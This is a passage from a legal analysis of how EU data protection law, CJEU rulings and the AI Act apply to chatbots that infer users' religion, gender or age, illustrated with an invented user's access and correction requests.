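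The ruling makes practical sense. An employer who wrongly believes that an applicant is Muslim can reject him just as easily as one who is right. And if Article 9 protected only the 300 people whose labels were correct, the company would have to find out everybody's real religion to know which labels were illegal.

One argument for a narrower reading is that data can "reveal" only what is true, so a mistaken inference that a Christian is Muslim would not be covered. A broad reading also has no obvious limit, since a surname can hint at ethnicity and a food order at religion. If all such data were treated as sensitive, companies would ask for consent so often that users would stop reading the requests.

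This objection is serious for raw data. The CJEU partly met it by requiring that the data actually allow the trait to be revealed, but did not say how strong the clue must be. The objection has little force against a label such as "probably Muslim", because the company that records it has drawn the conclusion itself. The EU's data protection authorities also hold that an inference about a sensitive trait can be special-category data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

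A change that the European Commission considered and dropped provides further support. A draft of its proposed amendments, leaked in November 2025, would have kept the extra protection only for data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of a courier firm that tracks an employee's phone to a clinic every lunchtime, infers an illness, and keeps the inference on file for decisions about promotion. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the Commission removed the limit before publishing its proposal. The Commission would have had little reason to draft the limit unless existing law already covered inferences.

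### A title on a train ticket

Companies still have to follow the GDPR's general rules when they guess age or gender. One of these is data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. The CJEU applied it to gender on 9 January 2025 in *Mousse* (C-394/23). SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", and an association challenged the practice. The court held that a railway does not need a customer's gender identity to sell a ticket and can greet everyone politely without it (Agence Europe, *A customer’s gender identity is not necessary*).

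Since a railway can't require customers to state a title, such as "Mr" or "Ms", just so it can address them courteously in emails, a chatbot company will struggle to argue that it must infer one for the same purpose. But the case was about a compulsory question on a form, so the ruling is easier to apply to a gender field in a user profile than to a pronoun in a model's reply. A company could say that its model wrote "she" because the word seemed to fit the context, and that nobody collected any data.

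EU equality law also restricts what companies do with guesses about age and sex. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* state that this law applies when a system classifies people by age or sex, or when the result discriminates against them. The guidelines also state that consumer lenders may not use special-category data or information from social networks to judge whether a borrower can repay.

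### When a gender record is inaccurate

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 lets people have errors corrected. In *Deldits* (C-247/23, 2025), the CJEU had to decide how these rules apply to gender. An Iranian known in the case as VP obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of being transgender. According to the court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), medical certificates described VP as born female with a male gender identity, but the asylum register recorded VP as female. The Hungarian authority would not change the entry without proof of surgery.

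The CJEU ruled that an authority must correct a record of a person's gender identity if it is inaccurate, and that accuracy depends on why the data were collected. Inside Privacy's *CJEU rules on right of rectification of gender identity* explains that the authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof of surgery.

The purpose of a record affects whether it counts as accurate. Suppose a chatbot company's records contain the entry "predicted gender: male, 70%" for a woman. If the entry exists only to measure the model's mistakes, the company can reasonably argue that it is accurate, because the model did make that prediction, and changing it would spoil the measurement. But if the company uses the entry to choose her adverts, it is treating her as a man, and she has a strong claim to have the entry corrected.

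National courts may still read *Deldits* narrowly. EU Law Analysis (2026), a legal blog, describes a later case in which a transgender woman asked for a Hungarian register to show her lived gender. She argued that the register's entry was for "sex", not "sex at birth". Hungary's supreme court rejected the claim.

### The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban covers software that claims to identify a caller's race from their voice, and software that guesses users' politics from their photographs to send them political messages. A user's consent doesn't lift the ban, although explicit consent can permit the use of sensitive data under the GDPR.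 The Future of Privacy Forum wants further guidance on how the two laws apply together.

The AI Act's list also leaves out age, gender and health. A company can therefore build a voice agent that guesses whether a caller is female or ill without breaching this ban.

The ban is also limited to biometric data. The AI Act defines this term more broadly than the GDPR does, so measurements of a face or voice can count even if nobody uses them to identify anyone. Typed words generally don't count, though the rhythm of someone's typing might. The ban therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that infers a user's religion from her questions about fasting.

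Under the Meta judgment, Article 9 of the GDPR applies whatever the company was trying to find out, whereas the AI Act's ban depends heavily on what a system is designed to infer. A speech model whose activations happen to carry information about race is probably not a "biometric categorisation system" if no one built it to sort people by race.

The AI Act separately bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A school's voice tutor may not infer from a pupil's tone that he is bored. A companion app may do so at his home, but its operator must tell him that it does. Operators of lawful biometric categorisation systems have the same duty to inform people, with a few exceptions, mainly for law enforcement. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to five guesses.

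| Guess | Special-category data under the GDPR | Banned by the AI Act | AI Act duty to tell the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group from a selfie | No | No | Yes |
| Gender from a voice | No | No | Yes |
| Religion from a voice | Yes | Yes | Does not arise |
| Religion from typed words | Yes | No | No |
| Pregnancy from typed words | Yes | No | No |

The definition of biometric categorisation excludes features that are both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. One example is a filter that lets shoppers see a product on their own faces. A company may struggle to avoid the duty by arguing that guessing gender is only a minor part of its voice service, because a voice agent can usually answer a question without knowing the caller's gender.

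Companies must also tell people that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule doesn't help with silent inference, because most chatbot users already know they are using a chatbot and want to know what it has guessed about them.

Emotion recognition systems count as high-risk, as do biometric systems that infer Article 9 traits but fall outside the ban, and software for filtering job applicants, whatever data it uses. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It did not delay the bans. The amendment also gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated output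 in machine-readable form, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Such a mark does not show users what a chatbot has inferred about them.

### One user's request

Ines, an invented user in Vienna, asked a chatbot for halal recipes because a colleague was coming to dinner. Weeks later, the chatbot still suggests halal restaurants and mentions their opening hours during Ramadan. Ines, who isn't Muslim, wants to see what the company has inferred about her, correct it and stop the company from making such inferences again.

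She starts with Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access. The company normally has a month to send her a copy of her personal data and explain what it uses the data for, who receives them and where they came from. What she gets back depends on where the guess about her is held.

| Where the guess is | Can she see it? | Can she correct it? | Can she stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profile field, "religion: Muslim" | Yes | Yes | Yes, by having it erased |
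| A note in the chatbot's memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, by deleting the note |
| Nowhere, but the model infers it again from the old chat | Only the chat | No, since the chat is accurate | Perhaps, by deleting the chat |
| Only in the activations while the model replies | No | Only by telling the chatbot | Not reliably |

The law works fairly well in the first two cases. The company must disclose the field or the note, and it can't rely on its legitimate interests to justify a label about Ines's religion. Unless she gave explicit consent or another exception applies, the company had no right to create the label and must erase it. Under the Meta judgment, these rules apply even if the label is wrong.

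In the other two cases, the company can truthfully answer that it holds no record of Ines's religion. It would send her hundreds of pages of conversations, including the recipes. A probe might read the guess from the model's activations, but the company doesn't normally keep those after a reply, and none of the four rulings requires it to recreate them. The GDPR still applies to the inference, because even brief use of data counts as use, but Ines has no practical way to prove that the inference happened.

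If Ines corrects the guess by telling the chatbot that she isn't Muslim, it may return to the stereotype later, as Neplenbroek and colleagues found with other traits. The company could store her correction permanently, but a note about what she does or doesn't believe is itself likely to be special-category data. It would be better to store an instruction that doesn't mention religion, such as "don't filter restaurants by diet". The company also shouldn't demand evidence from her. *Deldits* allows authorities to ask for relevant evidence about gender, but it is hard to imagine what document would show that someone is not a Muslim.

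If the chatbot had wrongly guessed that Ines was a man, she would have a weaker claim, because Article 9 doesn't cover gender. She could object under Article 21 if the company relied on its legitimate interests, and it would have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue. If it used the guess for direct marketing, it would have to stop in any case. OpenAI takes objections to its age prediction by email. But the right to object doesn't apply when a company relies on its contract with the user, so a company might argue that personalised answers are the service she signed up for. She could then cite *Mousse* and ask why the service needs her gender.

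Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Restaurant recommendations don't have such effects, so the article won't help with them. Someone subject to a decision it covers can usually explain their side, contest the result and ask for a human to review it. An adult whom an age predictor has moved to the teen version of a service might argue that losing features is a significant effect, but this would be much harder to establish than for a refused loan.

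Ines can also complain for free to Austria's data protection authority. This may be her best option if the company never recorded the guess, because the authority can demand access to the company's systems. The authority could run a matched-pair test on copies of her account, with and without the recipe conversation, and see whether the restaurants change. She could also sue for compensation, but she would have to show that she suffered damage, whereas the Illinois Act sets fixed sums.

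### Amendments still under negotiation

Other parts of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR but are not yet law. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states' governments had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two must then negotiate a final text.

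The Council's text includes a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI training data by accident. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), on a German AI news site, explains that a company couldn't collect such data on purpose and would have to delete any that it found. If deletion were technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the system's answers and away from third parties. The exception would not cover a deliberate label such as "religion: Muslim", but it is less clear whether it would cover a guess that a model makes in passing. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities described the Commission's version of the exception as covering the operation of AI systems as well as their development. In EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) they supported the idea but asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a system's life. Without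 these changes, a company might argue that the exception covers a chatbot's unrecorded guess about Ines because the guess was incidental.

Another new article, 88bis, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI with personal data. According to KIberblick, they would still have to weigh their interests against the user's, and users could still object. Given these limits, the privacy campaign group noyb seems to overstate the change in *AI* (2026) when it calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' profits would typically override users' rights. But the change would make guesses about age and gender easier to defend.

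Requests like Ines's could become easier to refuse. The Council wants to give companies more room to reject access requests that are unfounded or excessive, though KIberblick notes that the Council's announcement left open how far this would go. The Commission's proposal went further in one respect, by treating the use of access requests for purposes other than data protection as a sign of abuse. Under that proposal, a company might have refused a user's request for her profile if she made it because she suspected that a chatbot had given her worse salary advice than it would give a man. The authorities opposed this part of the proposal.

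Under the Council's changes, outsiders who receive chat logs without names would also not be handling personal data if they couldn't identify the people concerned. A firm could then guess thousands of users' religions, in the kind of test Zaman and Garimella ran on donated ChatGPT histories, without any duty to answer those users. The GDPR would apply again once the firm passed the results to somebody who could identify the users.
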